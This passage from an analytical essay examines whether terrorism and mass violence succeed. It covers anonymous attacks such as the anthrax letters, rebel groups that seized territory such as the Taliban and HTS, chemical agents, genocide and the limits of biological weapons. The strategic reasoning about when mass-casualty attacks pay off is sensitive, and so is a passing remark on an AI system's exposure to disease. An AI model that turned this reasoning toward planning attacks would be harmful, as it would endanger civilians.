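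The United States used no chemical or nuclear weapons in Afghanistan, but it had shown no sign of planning to, so this is hardly evidence that the threat worked. A demand to stop the bombing would have tested bin Laden's claim within days. His implied promise to hold back also gave little assurance, because al-Qaeda had carried out the September 11 attacks without any such provocation.

| Case | Demand | Name | Proof of capability | Believable promise to stop |
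|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum, 1994–1995 | None | Denied responsibility | Yes | No |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | None | None | Yes | No |
| Caesium in Moscow, 1995 | Known in outline | Yes | Possession only | No |
| Bin Laden's claim, 2001 | A condition the US already met | Yes | None | No |

Two of the four attackers proved that they could kill, and both hid their identities. The other two gave their names but offered little proof. Four cases could easily show this pattern by chance, but it is also what we should expect, because proving a capability gives investigators evidence. A group that sends a government a sample of its weapon gives them something to analyse, and the anthrax in the letters eventually led the FBI to a flask in Maryland. Schelling thought terrorists could demonstrate a nuclear weapon without exploding it, and perhaps they could, but a demonstration would set off an enormous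 search.

### A signature without an identity

An attacker can make demands without revealing its identity, as long as it has a signature that nobody else can forge. Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician known as the Unabomber, killed three people with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. He used the initials "FC" and gave newspapers a secret number so that they could recognise his letters without knowing who he was. In 1995 he offered to stop killing if a major newspaper published his long essay against industrial society. The attorney general and the director of the FBI encouraged publication, and *The Washington Post* printed the essay that September.

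Kaczynski's promise was no more trustworthy than any other murderer's, but he asked for so little that officials thought publishing his manifesto was worth the risk. They also hoped that a reader would recognise the author. His brother did, which led the FBI to arrest Kaczynski in April 1996.

He had asked only for publicity, which a newspaper could provide in a day. A troop withdrawal takes months and usually involves negotiations, and each message gives investigators another chance to identify the sender. In *Credit Claiming in the Age of Publicity and Surveillance*, Avdan, Hoffman and Onder hypothesize that groups which often claim attacks survive for less time, especially where the state has advanced communications. Even if they do, claiming may not be the cause, because the groups that claim most may also fight most openly.

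### When anonymity is no handicap

An attacker who does not want a concession, such as one who wants to kill as many people as possible, does not need to claim the attack. The anthrax mailer's anonymous letters closed two major mail centres for years, and making a demand would not have kept them closed longer.

An attacker that wants to provoke retaliation can benefit from either staying anonymous or being identified. If it hopes to start a war between two others, it does better when the one it attacks blames the other, so a truthful claim would defeat its purpose. Victims can easily suspect the wrong party, as they did at first with the anthrax letters. Other attackers want the victim to retaliate against them. The US National Academies warn that near-certain identification may deter some groups from nuclear terrorism, but not those that seek retaliation to start a wider war or bring on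 the apocalypse. They put Islamic State in this category, along with American "accelerationists", who want to hasten the collapse of society.

State sponsors of terrorism may also prefer that attacks go unclaimed, because they can then weaken an enemy while denying involvement. Small Wars Journal reports that sponsors often press groups not to claim attacks. Abrahms and Conrad found no consistent evidence of this, and in one version of their analysis sponsored groups claimed attacks slightly more often.

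For an attacker who only wants to kill, being identified matters mainly if it happens in time to prevent the next attack. Police searched Aum's compounds two days after the subway attack because they had already been preparing to do so. Ivins, if he was the anthrax mailer, kept working at the same laboratory for most of the seven years after the letters.

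## Armed groups that came to hold territory or a state, 1962 to 2026

A group that wants to rule has to identify itself, because people cannot pay taxes to an unknown attacker. Nearly a quarter of civil wars since 1945 have ended in a rebel victory (Thaler 2026, *When Rebels Win*). The six groups below all killed civilians and came to control a region or a country. Two also used chemical agents.

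| Group | What it gained | Outside help | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Liberation Front (FLN) | Algeria, 1962 | Bases in Tunisia and Morocco, arms from Arab states | Algeria's only legal party until 1989 |
| Hezbollah | Much of southern Lebanon, up to the border from 2000 | Iran and Syria | A party and a private army inside the Lebanese state |
| Tamil Tigers | Much of northern Sri Lanka, from 1990 | India at first, later Tamils abroad | Destroyed in 2009 |
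| Islamic State | Large parts of Iraq and Syria, 2014 | Foreign volunteers but no state sponsor | Lost its last territory in 2019 |
| Taliban | Afghanistan, 2021 | Pakistan | Governs the country |
| Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) | Damascus, 2024 | Turkish troops around its enclave | Its leader is Syria's president |

### Algeria's war of independence

The FLN began its war against French rule in November 1954 with several hundred lightly armed men. In August 1955 its fighters and local villagers killed more than 100 people around the port of Philippeville, many of them European civilians. The French army and settler vigilantes then killed over 1,200 Muslims by the official count, or about 12,000 by the FLN's count. The FLN's attack won no concession from France. It helped the FLN because the reprisals mostly killed people who had taken no part in the attack, and moderate Algerians lost hope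 of a compromise.

In 1956 the FLN began bombing cafés in Algiers. French paratroopers destroyed its network in the city within about a year, but they tortured so many suspects that it caused a scandal in France. By 1960 the army had also broken up most of the FLN's larger rural units, and fortified borders kept much of the FLN's remaining force in Tunisia and Morocco.

President Charles de Gaulle nevertheless offered Algerians self-determination in 1959 and agreed to independence in 1962. France had about 400,000 troops in Algeria, many of them conscripts, and could not bring them home while most of the Muslim majority wanted French rule to end. The FLN had also set up a government in exile, which other states recognised and de Gaulle could negotiate with.

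According to Slate, Fortna concedes that the French withdrawal from Algeria may be a terrorist success outside her data. Terrorism helped the FLN, mainly by provoking reprisals that brought it recruits. But this required a large population that already had grievances against France and could turn to the FLN. Aum had no such population, so a Japanese crackdown after the subway attack was not going to drive millions of people towards it.

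Algeria also fits poorly with the view that states give way only when they have little at stake. France treated Algeria as part of its own territory, and about a million Europeans lived there. France still gave way, though only after more than seven years of war and hundreds of thousands of deaths, most of them Algerian.

The OAS also used terrorism in Algeria, and it failed completely. French officers and settlers formed it in 1961 to keep Algeria French, and it killed around 2,000 people in little more than a year, most of them Muslims. It had explosives, military training and sympathisers in the army, but most people in France and in Algeria did not support it. Its killings helped make it impossible for the settlers to stay, and most of them left in 1962.

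Independence did not settle which part of the FLN would govern. The guerrillas inside the country had done most of the fighting, but the FLN's army on the borders was larger, better armed and mostly intact. In September 1962 it marched into Algiers and installed its ally, Ahmed Ben Bella.

### Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers

The 1983 barracks bombing made Hezbollah's backers famous, but the movement built its control of southern Lebanon gradually. Iran paid for fighters, clinics and schools. When Lebanon's civil war ended in 1990, Syria let Hezbollah keep its weapons while other militias gave theirs up. Hezbollah entered parliament in 1992, and when Israel left the border strip in 2000, it already had people there who could take over.

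In May 2008 the Lebanese government tried to shut down Hezbollah's private telephone network. Hezbollah's fighters seized much of West Beirut within days, and the government dropped the plan. Hezbollah's coercion succeeded. Its demand was narrow, and its fighters could leave once the government met it. Hezbollah did not try to govern the whole country, where Shia Muslims are a minority.

The Tamil Tigers wanted a separate state for Sri Lanka's Tamils. They took over much of the north in 1990, when Indian peacekeeping troops left, and later ran courts, a police force and a tax system there. They defeated the Sri Lankan army in large battles. The government agreed to a ceasefire in 2002, after the Tigers had captured an important base at Elephant Pass and badly damaged the economy by raiding the country's main airport.

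The Tamil Tigers lost allies because of their terrorism. India had armed and trained them in the 1980s, but it banned them after one of their suicide bombers killed Rajiv Gandhi, a former prime minister, in 1991. Western governments later restricted their fundraising among Tamils abroad. In 2004 their eastern commander broke away, taking thousands of fighters out of the war. The Sri Lankan army overran the Tigers' last positions in May 2009 and killed their leader.

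In 2006, Abrahms counted the Tamil Tigers' campaign for a state as one of three successes, but by 2009 the Tigers had lost all their territory. If he had scored the campaigns after that, his table would show only two successes, both by Hezbollah.

### Islamic State

Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq. In June 2014 it captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, with perhaps 1,500 fighters. The garrison was officially many times larger, but much of it existed only on paper. Later that year the Iraqi government found 50,000 soldiers on its payroll who never turned up for duty. Many of Mosul's Sunni Arabs also disliked the mainly Shia government in Baghdad and were unwilling to defend it.

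Terrorism contributed more in Islamic State's case than in Lebanon or Sri Lanka. For years before Mosul fell, the group extorted money from businesses there and murdered officials and policemen, which supports Thomas's argument about killing selected victims. It also published films of its executions, which gave soldiers who had seen them more reason to run. At its height Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's.

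The same methods helped to destroy Islamic State. Days after taking Mosul, its fighters murdered well over a thousand captured recruits from a base near Tikrit, which showed other soldiers that surrender would not save them. The United States began bombing in August 2014, as the group killed Yazidis and advanced on the Kurdish capital, Erbil. Films of American hostages being beheaded then strengthened public support for a wider campaign. Islamic State demanded that the bombing stop, but it could not reach the aircraft, and it had given its enemies good reason to think that a truce would only help it expand.

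Iraqi, Kurdish and Syrian forces, with American air support, took Islamic State's last village in March 2019. It has kept fighting as an underground group. Lister (2026) reported in *Syria Weekly* on 1 December 2026 that the group had carried out a deadly attack in Hasakeh, in north-eastern Syria.

### Chemical agents in the hands of groups with armies

The Tigers used chlorine against a Sri Lankan army camp in June 1990, when they were short of heavy weapons. The gas injured dozens of soldiers, and some of it drifted back towards the Tigers. They did not make chlorine a regular weapon, although they fought for another 19 years and developed a small navy and a few aircraft in that time.

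Between late 2006 and mid-2007, al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to a series of bombs. The CIA officer who led the effort against the bombers later said that the explosions, not the chlorine, killed people. Several of the attacks were in Anbar province, where Sunni tribes were turning against the group. The tribes did not return to its side, and it soon lost most of its territory there.

Islamic State's chemical weapons are unlikely to have won it any important territory. The group used chlorine dozens of times against Iraqi and Kurdish forces, and between 2015 and 2017 it also made mustard agent, though at low concentrations. It took Mosul before it had made any mustard agent, and it lost both Mosul and Raqqa, its Syrian capital, in 2017 after years of using chemicals. The weapons injured soldiers and forced them to carry protective equipment, but did not stop their advance.

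Holding territory helped armed groups develop weapons more than the weapons helped them gain or hold territory. In *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors*, Lucey (2021) compared Islamic State with Aum and concluded that a chemical programme becomes more likely when a group has a safe haven or can switch to a different technical approach. Two cases are weak evidence, but research he reviews on other weapons supports the point about havens. The Provisional IRA developed its own mortars and Colombia's FARC rebels built submarines, and both needed somewhere to experiment undisturbed.

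A haven also gives a group's enemies somewhere to attack. American aircraft bombed Islamic State's chemical sites, and in 2016 American special forces captured one of the programme's leaders. Lucey describes the terrorism scholar James Forest's argument that more complex weapons cost more and fail more often, so practical leaders have reason to choose simpler ones. Islamic State spent far more of its effort on car bombs and rifles than on chemical weapons.

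Chemical weapons apparently helped the Syrian government take ground. In April 2018 a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, and international inspectors later concluded that a government helicopter had carried it out. The next day, the rebels in the town agreed to leave. But the army had already surrounded Douma and retaken most of the area around it. The government's demand was also clear, and the rebels could meet it by taking buses to the north. A group without an army could have used the same chemical, but it could not have offered to lift a siege in return for the rebels' departure.

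### How the Taliban returned

The Taliban first governed Afghanistan in the 1990s. They lost power in 2001, when the United States invaded because they had sheltered al-Qaeda, the group that carried out the September 11 attacks. Weigand (2022), in *Why Did the Taliban Win (Again) in Afghanistan?*, notes that the Taliban offered to surrender in 2001 and 2003, but the Americans refused because they expected to win outright.

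The Taliban's recovery depended heavily on ordinary administration. Afghans widely regarded the government's courts as corrupt, and a land dispute could take years to settle. The Taliban set up rival courts in the districts, with appeal courts and a supreme court above them. *Rebel rule of law* (Jackson and Weigand, 2020) drew on dozens of interviews with Taliban and with civilians who used the Taliban courts. It found that these courts helped the Taliban consolidate control over territory and make civilians follow their rules.

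The Taliban also became efficient tax collectors. *Taliban Taxation in Afghanistan* (Amiri and Jackson, 2022) describes a "remarkably state-like" system with taxes on harvests, goods in transit and aid projects. Lorry drivers received printed receipts. Asia Times' *How the Taliban taxed its way to power* (2022) reports that many Afghans thought these taxes fairer than the government's, which often came with bribes. It also reports that local commanders took care not to provoke a backlash by asking for too much.

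The arrangement suited the Taliban unusually well because they did not have to pay for much government. According to the Afghanistan Analysts Network, their taxes funded the insurgency while foreign donors and taxpayers in government areas funded public services. Weigand adds that contractors supplying fuel to American bases often paid the Taliban to let their lorries through.

Money made the Taliban better at fighting soldiers. Sonin and Wright (2024) used differences in how suitable land was for growing opium to estimate how extra revenue affected Afghan rebels. Where rebels had more capacity, they attacked more often, used more complex tactics and did better against security forces, especially at well-defended targets. They argue that the money also paid for spies, who helped the rebels choose when and where to strike.

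None of this gave the Taliban control of the cities while American aircraft were overhead. In 2019 the United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes, and Afghan officials said that their forces were retaking ground. In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw. The number of strikes fell to 1,631 that year, almost half of them in the two months before the agreement, according to VOA. In May 2021 the Americans withdrew the contractors who maintained the Afghan air force's aircraft. Afghan units had depended on those aircraft for supplies, and many ran short of ammunition, food and water, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by SIGAR, then the American government's watchdog for spending on Afghanistan.

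The Afghan government was also weak in ways that had little to do with the Taliban. Turnout in its last election was about 10 percent. President Ashraf Ghani relied on a small circle of loyalists and kept replacing commanders. His government also did not believe that the Americans would leave. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022) reports that the Taliban gained control of half the country's 419 districts in about two months. They entered Kabul on 15 August 2021.

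### Getting soldiers to go home

The Afghan security forces supposedly had 300,000 members, about five for every Taliban fighter, according to The National Interest's *Inspector General Blames Trump's Taliban Deal for Afghan Collapse*. The real number was lower because the payroll included invented names. Many of the actual members surrendered under local deals that spared their lives and let them go home in exchange for their weapons.

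These deals were coercion, and they worked because the Taliban asked little of each man. By the earlier inequality, a target gives in when C < (p − q) × H. Suppose a soldier values his life at 100 and the shame and lost pay of surrender at 20. With American aircraft protecting his base, he has a 20 percent chance of dying if he fights and a 10 percent chance if he surrenders. Surrendering would save him an expected 10, less than the 20 he would lose, so he fights. Without the aircraft, his chance of dying if he fights rises to 60 percent, while his chance if he surrenders stays at 10 percent. The expected saving is now 50, so he surrenders.

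The figures are invented, but they show why the promise mattered as much as the threat. If the soldier had expected the Taliban to murder half of their prisoners, surrender would have saved him only 10 even without the aircraft, and he would have kept fighting. Weigand mentions reports that the Taliban disregarded promised amnesties after their victory, but enough soldiers believed the promises in the summer of 2021.

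Ghani's government never conceded. It insisted in negotiations that the Taliban join the existing republic, and the Taliban refused. The Taliban achieved their maximalist objective in two stages. First, the Americans granted their limited demand to leave. Then the Taliban removed the government by brute force, helped by thousands of small surrenders.

### What terrorism did for the Taliban

The Taliban killed many civilians. The United Nations attributed 4,904 civilian deaths and injuries to them in 2019, compared with 1,682 for Afghan government forces and 786 for international forces. The gap was much smaller for deaths alone, with 1,301 attributed to the Taliban and 1,239 to the other two combined. The Taliban's totals include bystanders to attacks on soldiers and officials, so they overstate the group's terrorism.

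Weigand argues that large attacks in the cities helped the Taliban by separating the state from its citizens. After each one, officials and foreigners withdrew further behind blast walls and into armoured vehicles. Ordinary people had no such protection, and being near a government building or convoy made them more likely to die. By 2014 and 2015 many villagers saw the state as distant and as belonging to corrupt elites and foreigners.

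Terrorism can plausibly help rebels in this way without winning any concession, and it may well have hastened the government's fall. But the effect built up over more than a decade, alongside other causes. A government that hides from its people loses their support only if they have an alternative, and the Taliban had courts and tax collectors in the countryside. Weigand also notes that the attacks created a problem for the Taliban after they won, because they had to govern city-dwellers who had lived through the bombings.

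The Taliban needed some of the old government's civil servants to run the state after they took Kabul. According to SIGAR's 2022 report, they put their own men in many senior posts but largely kept lower-ranking civil servants in their jobs, and the finance and health ministries and the central bank continued to perform some basic functions. Attacking Kabul with a mass-casualty weapon might have brought down the government sooner, but it would also have killed many of these civil servants.

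### From Idlib to Damascus

HTS began as al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, which carried out suicide bombings in Damascus and Aleppo early in the civil war. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, then known as Abu Muhammad al-Jolani, broke with al-Qaeda in 2016 and formed HTS with other factions the next year. He limited its aims to Syria. According to Al Majalla's *From jihadists to Syria's new rulers, HTS's evolution explained*, HTS carried out no operations abroad and eventually dismantled the rival group that al-Qaeda's leader had set up to replace it. Overthrowing the Syrian government was still a maximalist objective, but it no longer threatened other governments.

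HTS governed most of the north-western province of Idlib from 2017. The Irish Times' *How will Hayat Tahrir al-Sham rule Syria?* (2024) describes a tax collector taking at least 5 percent of the oil at the olive presses at harvest time. In 2020 Russia and Turkey agreed a ceasefire, and Turkish troops in the province made a new Syrian government offensive less likely. Al-Sharaa used the pause to build institutions that he could later extend to the rest of Syria, according to Le Rubicon's *Les efforts patients à l'origine du succès de Hayat Tahrir al-Cham à Alep* (2025). In December 2021 the group opened a military academy to train officers, Just Security reports.

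Governing also changed HTS. Patrick Haenni, a researcher who has spent long periods in Idlib since 2019, told Cypel and Grira in *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* that the experience had transformed the group so much that it was hard to classify. His view comes partly from time spent in territory that HTS controlled, where its critics had reason to be careful.

In April 2024 al-Sharaa told his commanders that he hoped they would soon celebrate a religious holiday in Aleppo and Damascus (Zelin, 2024, *The Patient Efforts Behind Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's Success in Aleppo*). HTS had about 18,000 fighters, most of them Syrians. The group attacked on 27 November alongside other factions, some backed by Turkey. President Bashar al-Assad fled to Moscow on 8 December. Rebels from the south reached Damascus and toppled his government, according to *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS)* (Fiennes and Ali, 2024), but HTS had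 the organisation to take charge there.

A rebel army of 18,000 could take Syria in 12 days only because the government was unable to fight. Assad's soldiers were poorly paid, and many left. Russia was busy fighting in Ukraine, and Israel had just killed Hezbollah's leader and many of the commanders who had helped Assad survive earlier in the war. HTS caused none of this, but its years of preparation let it take advantage when the government weakened, which dozens of other Syrian rebel groups could not do.

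The early suicide bombings may have brought the group recruits and a reputation, but there is little sign that terrorism contributed to its 2024 victory. By then the group's terrorist past was mainly an obstacle. The United States had offered a $10 million reward for al-Sharaa, and HTS had to persuade Syria's minorities and foreign governments that it had changed. Its representatives spent the weeks after the victory meeting Arab and Western diplomats, according to *Early Insights following the Collapse of the Syrian Regime* (Drevon 2025).

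Much of that effort succeeded. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* notes that al-Sharaa made a state visit to Berlin on 30 March 2026. *À Doha, al-Charaa souligne les progrès de la Syrie depuis sa libération* (Al Hariri, 2026), a report by the state news agency, says he spoke as president at the Doha Forum on 5 December. Lister's survey of late November mentions contacts with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and the appointment of Ilham Ahmed, a leading Kurdish politician, to parliament. The new government has found it harder to establish control of the country. In March 2025, forces aligned with it took part in massacres of Alawites, the minority to which Assad belongs. Unrest in the north delayed the Berlin visit by more than two months.

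The new government has also inherited what remains of Assad's chemical weapons. In November 2026 its emergency minister went to The Hague to explain how it was dealing with them (Alzuhairi, 2026, *Syria outlines efforts in The Hague to address deposed regime's Chemical Weapons*). Assad had used nerve agent and chlorine against his own people, but neither helped him once his army stopped fighting.

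### A blockade in Mali

JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in West Africa, has built power in rural Mali by fighting soldiers, taxing villages and settling disputes. In September 2025 it began attacking fuel convoys bound for the capital, Bamako, and that autumn the government closed schools across the country for two weeks because of the resulting fuel shortage.

A blockade suits coercion better than a massacre does, because the group imposing it can ease it for anyone who complies. JNIM had also banned a large bus company from the roads, but let its buses run again after the company agreed that female passengers would wear the veil. A group without fighters along the roads could not have made such a bargain, however deadly its weapons.

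### What the Taliban's victory does to the statistics

In Fortna's data, none of the 24 rebel groups that used high-casualty terrorism had won, compared with about 20 percent of the others. The Taliban have since won, which raises the success rate from zero to about 4 percent, whether they count as one of the 24 or as a 25th.

That is still well below 20 percent, but the evidence for a real difference is weaker. If each group had an independent 20 percent chance of winning, 24 attempts would produce at most one victory about 1 time in 30, and none about 1 time in 200.

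Counting HTS could weaken it further. If its early bombings qualify it as a group that used terrorism, the total becomes two victories in 26 attempts, and a result that poor or worse would happen by chance about 8 percent of the time. But HTS formed after Fortna published her study, so a fair update would also have to include the other groups of that period that used terrorism and did not win, such as Islamic State and Boko Haram in Nigeria, and any newer rebels that avoided terrorism.

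The list that Abrahms used in 2006 left out the Taliban because the State Department had never designated them as a foreign terrorist organization. They became the most successful insurgents of the following 20 years, so including them would have added a failure at the time and a success later.

Groups that kill many civilians can take power, as the Taliban and HTS have. Neither case shows that killing civilians brought them to power, and both fit Abrahms's narrower claim that groups gain more by fighting soldiers. Wirtz (2021), introducing a forum on Abrahms's work, notes that Abrahms does not present attacking soldiers as a reliable way to succeed. The Tigers fought soldiers very well for decades, collected taxes and ran courts, but a stronger army destroyed their state in a campaign of nearly three years.

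## Mass killing meant to eliminate people, not to extract concessions

The Taliban needed living Afghans to pay taxes and staff ministries, and any coercer needs living officials who can decide to give in. An eliminationist attacker, who aims to remove or kill a population, needs neither. Most research on whether terrorism works measures how often attackers got what they demanded, so it is a poor guide to how often an eliminationist attacker would succeed.

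### When giving in would not help

By the earlier inequality, victims who expect to die whether or not they comply have no reason to concede. Coercion then fails, but an attacker trying to eliminate them doesn't need their compliance. Victims can still thwart the attack by escaping, hiding or fighting back, and outsiders can help them.

Driving people out is a less clear case than killing them. An attacker who only wants empty land can frighten the inhabitants into leaving. This is a form of coercion, because they expect the attacker to let them go if they leave. How an attacker treats people who are already fleeing is therefore good evidence of its aim.

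### What leaders have wanted from mass killing

Valentino (2013), in *Final Solutions*, defines mass killing as the intentional killing of a massive number of noncombatants, meaning at least 50,000 deaths within five years. He argues that it usually begins with a small group of powerful leaders, often without active support from the rest of society, and that ethnic hatred matters less than people assume. The Wilson Quarterly's *Final Solutions* summarizes his view that elites choose mass killing rationally, to win power or keep it when they feel threatened.

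Valentino separates "dispossessive" mass killings, which strip a population of its land or way of life, from "coercive" ones, which try to make people submit. Karas (2022), in *On Mass Killings Generally and Consolidative Mass Killings Specifically*, finds the scheme valuable but incomplete. Valentino acknowledges that it does not cover the mass killings in Indonesia and Uganda. Karas also objects that a category such as "ethnic" mass killing describes a feature of the violence without explaining its cause. Dispossession does not always mean elimination, because Communist governments that seized peasants' land still needed peasants to farm it.

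Governments at war have had a similar pair of motives for attacking civilians. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003. Some governments attacked civilians out of desperation in a long, costly war, hoping to make the enemy quit. His example is Britain's starvation blockade of Germany in the First World War. Others wanted to annex land and saw its inhabitants as future rebels. In such wars, the attackers displace or kill civilians to make way for settlers, according to *Victims of War* in The Wilson Quarterly. Downes adds in *Targeting Civilians in War* that democracies have been especially likely to target civilians when desperate.

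If Valentino and Downes are right, most leaders who order mass killings expect to benefit from them. They want land for their own people or a country with fewer opponents, so they have no use for a weapon that might kill everyone. The Holocaust fits this account less well. Germany deported hundreds of thousands of Jews from Hungary in 1944, when it was losing the war and the killing did nothing to prevent its defeat. Nazi leaders may have thought they were acting strategically, because they held the delusion that Jews were a mortal threat.

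### The attack on the Yazidis

Most of the world's Yazidis, a religious minority whom Islamic State reviled as infidels, lived around Mount Sinjar in northern Iraq. On 3 August 2014 hundreds of Islamic State fighters attacked the area from several directions. *They came to destroy* (2016), a report by a UN Human Rights Council commission of inquiry, found that Islamic State had committed genocide. In law, genocide means committing any of several acts, of which killing is only one, with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part.

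The fighters met little or no resistance. Kurdish soldiers were the only security force in the region, and many withdrew without effectively warning the villagers. Sinjar had few military objectives, and the attackers concentrated on capturing Yazidis. They took the main roads, set up checkpoints and sent out patrols to look for fleeing families. If they had wanted only the land, they could have let the families go.

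Islamic State fighters executed Yazidi men and older boys who refused to convert to Islam, sold women and girls into sexual slavery, and put younger boys into training camps. The demand for conversion gave some individuals a choice, as coercion does, but the Yazidis could not survive as a people by complying, because forced conversion was one of the ways Islamic State tried to destroy them.

Tens of thousands of people fled up the mountain, where Islamic State besieged them in temperatures above 50°C. American airstrikes began on 8 August. Syrian Kurdish forces then opened a corridor, and most of those trapped escaped through it between 9 and 13 August.

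*Mortality and kidnapping estimates for the Yazidi population* (Cetorelli, Sasson and colleagues, 2017) estimates that 3,100 Yazidis died, based on a survey of 988 displaced households at the end of 2015. Islamic State fighters executed 1,400 of them, and 1,700 died in the siege of Mount Sinjar, nearly all of them children. Islamic State kidnapped another 6,800 people. The true numbers are probably higher, because a family with no survivors could not answer the survey. If the number of families that disappeared completely equals the number that were captured together but had a member escape, the total killed or kidnapped rises from 9,900 to about 12,900.

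Islamic State killed less than 1 percent of the about 400,000 Yazidis who had lived around Sinjar. It could have killed many of the people it enslaved, so the death toll understates its ability to kill. Still, most Yazidis survived because they had somewhere to run and armed outsiders helped them get there. The attack largely succeeded in emptying Sinjar, at least for a time, without concessions from any government. More than 300,000 Yazidis ended up in Iraq's Kurdistan region.

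### Killers, time and nowhere to go

The Rwandan genocide of 1994 was far deadlier, and the killers had advantages that Islamic State lacked at Sinjar. The economist Rogall puts the toll at about 800,000 Tutsi in about 100 days. Extremists controlled the government, the army and much of the local administration. Roadblocks and identity cards that recorded ethnicity made escape difficult, and most of the UN peacekeepers left. The killing ended only when a Tutsi-led rebel army defeated the government.

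It also took a great many people. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) matches records from about 1.6 million trials in Rwanda's community courts and estimates that the courts found between 229,069 and 234,155 people guilty of a violent offence. That is one convicted person for every three or four deaths in Rogall's toll. Court records are flawed evidence, and other estimates of the number of violent participants range from 175,000 to 600,000, but even the lowest figure is larger than most armies. Such wide participation is some evidence against Valentino's claim that leaders often manage without much active support, although 230,000 people were only about 3 percent of the population.

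Technology can reduce the number of people needed for mass killing. At the Treblinka death camp in occupied Poland, about 30 German staff and 100 guards murdered at least 700,000 Jews in little more than a year. But the camp saved labour only at the last stage, and it depended on the German army to occupy the country, police to force Jews into ghettos, and railways to carry the victims there.

Karas asks how the targets of mass killing can seem threatening yet be unable to defend themselves. Part of the answer is that the killers usually control the state, or at least the roads. A small group hiding from the police controls neither, and the people it attacks have the state on their side.

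### People who wanted almost everyone dead

A few small groups have nevertheless wanted killing on this scale. After the Second World War, about 50 Jewish survivors and former partisans led by the poet Abba Kovner planned to kill six million Germans in revenge for the Holocaust. They had no demands. British police arrested Kovner in December 1945 as he sailed back to Europe with poison, and the group turned to a smaller plan. In April 1946 its members poisoned bread at a camp for SS prisoners near Nuremberg. More than 2,000 prisoners fell ill, but no deaths have been confirmed.

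In 1972 Chicago police arrested two college students who had planned to kill most of humanity with disease and repopulate the world with a chosen few. They had already scaled down the plan when two of their recruits went to the police. Aum's leader also came to want a catastrophe, though he expected his followers to survive it. Eric Harris, one of two teenagers who murdered 12 students and a teacher at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his journal that he wanted to kill everyone except about five people.

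All of these attackers meant to spare somebody, which may not be a coincidence. Unlike a plan that spares its recruits, a plan to kill everyone can't promise them a future, and anyone who hears of it has a strong reason to inform the police. Such a plan is therefore most likely to come from one person or a very small group, which would have to supply all the necessary skills itself.

Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, argue that among non-state actors, only apocalyptic groups would be likely to seek a pandemic, and they report that exhaustive searches have found no such groups today. This offers some reassurance, but a search for groups can miss individuals, and Japanese police missed Aum's biological attacks while they were happening. The wish to destroy a particular people has been far more common, at least among the powerful. Nyseth Nzitatira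 and colleagues note that genocide killed more people in the 20th century than all homicides and related crimes combined.

The danger from individuals depends on how often the wish and the ability occur in the same person. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. If the two traits are independent,

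expected number of people with both = N × m × k

where N is the world's population, m is the share who want to kill almost everyone, and k is the share who could do it. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in 10 million has the wish and one in 100,000 has the ability. With 8.2 billion people alive, 820 would have the wish, but the expected number with both would be only 0.008. If the ability spread to one person in 100, the expected number would be about eight.

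Nobody knows m, and the two traits may not be independent. Violent despair probably makes it harder to finish long scientific training or work well with colleagues, which would keep the overlap small. But training does not guarantee good intentions. If the Justice Department was right about the anthrax letters, the attacker was a skilled government scientist his employers had trusted for years.

### Whether a disease could replace an army

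A contagious disease could in principle remove most of the requirements that earlier killers faced. Because it spreads from person to person, whoever releases it need not hold territory, recruit killers or even stay alive. Fleeing saved most of the Yazidis, but people fleeing an outbreak could spread the disease further.

The history of the Americas gives this argument some support. European diseases killed far more of the indigenous population than guns did, mostly without anyone intending it. But in 1763 Jeffery Amherst, who led the British forces in North America, urged an officer to spread smallpox among Native Americans in order to "extirpate" them. According to Transformer, it is unclear how many of the hundred people who died in the Ohio Country that year were victims of his plan. Europeans also relied on armies and a steady supply of settlers to take the continent.

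One objection is that even a terrible disease leaves survivors. If a is the share of people who catch it and f is the share of those who die,

survivors = N × (1 − a × f)

A disease that infected 80 percent of the world's population and killed half of those infected would be the worst catastrophe in history, but almost 5 billion people would still be alive. If both rates were 95 percent, about 800 million would remain. As the danger became obvious, people would also lower both rates by staying apart, closing borders and developing treatments. However, many survivors might later die from hunger or the collapse of medical care, which these estimates leave out.

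An attacker who wants everyone dead fails if a few isolated communities survive, but one who wants as many deaths as possible would have succeeded long before only those communities were left.

Diseases are hard to control, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to eliminate one population and keep another. Japan used biological weapons against China during the Second World War, and a Japanese prisoner later told American interrogators that over 1,700 of Japan's own soldiers had died after entering an area it had contaminated. His figure is uncertain. COVID-19 has since shown that borders do little to contain a contagious disease. An attacker who hopes to survive, or wants its own people to hold the land afterwards, has good reason to choose another method. An AI system could not catch the disease, though it might still depend on people to keep its hardware running.

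### States' experience with biological weapons

States have had more money and time to explore these weapons than any terrorist, and they have found little use for them. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries with organised biological weapons programmes since the start of the 20th century, and never more than ten at once. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never possessed an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed the ability to spread biological agents on a large scale. Japan's campaign in China is the only large-scale use of biological weapons in war.

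Many biological weapons programmes began without a clear military purpose. Influential scientists argued that the weapons were possible but had only vague ideas of what an army would do with them. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and lasted more than six decades, yet historians have found so little evidence of a doctrine that they question whether the Soviet armed forces ever worked out how to use the weapons in battle. Secrecy also made the weapons useless as a deterrent. Britain, France and the United States gave up their programmes and relied on nuclear weapons instead. Most programmes since 1945 have belonged to intelligence and security services, which wanted ways to assassinate people.

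Some scholars think a moral taboo explains why states have held back. Cross and Carus put more weight on how little use the weapons were, and argue that governments found it easy to ban something they did not need. They also doubt that scientific advances will change this, because better technology does not by itself give a government a reason to want the weapons.

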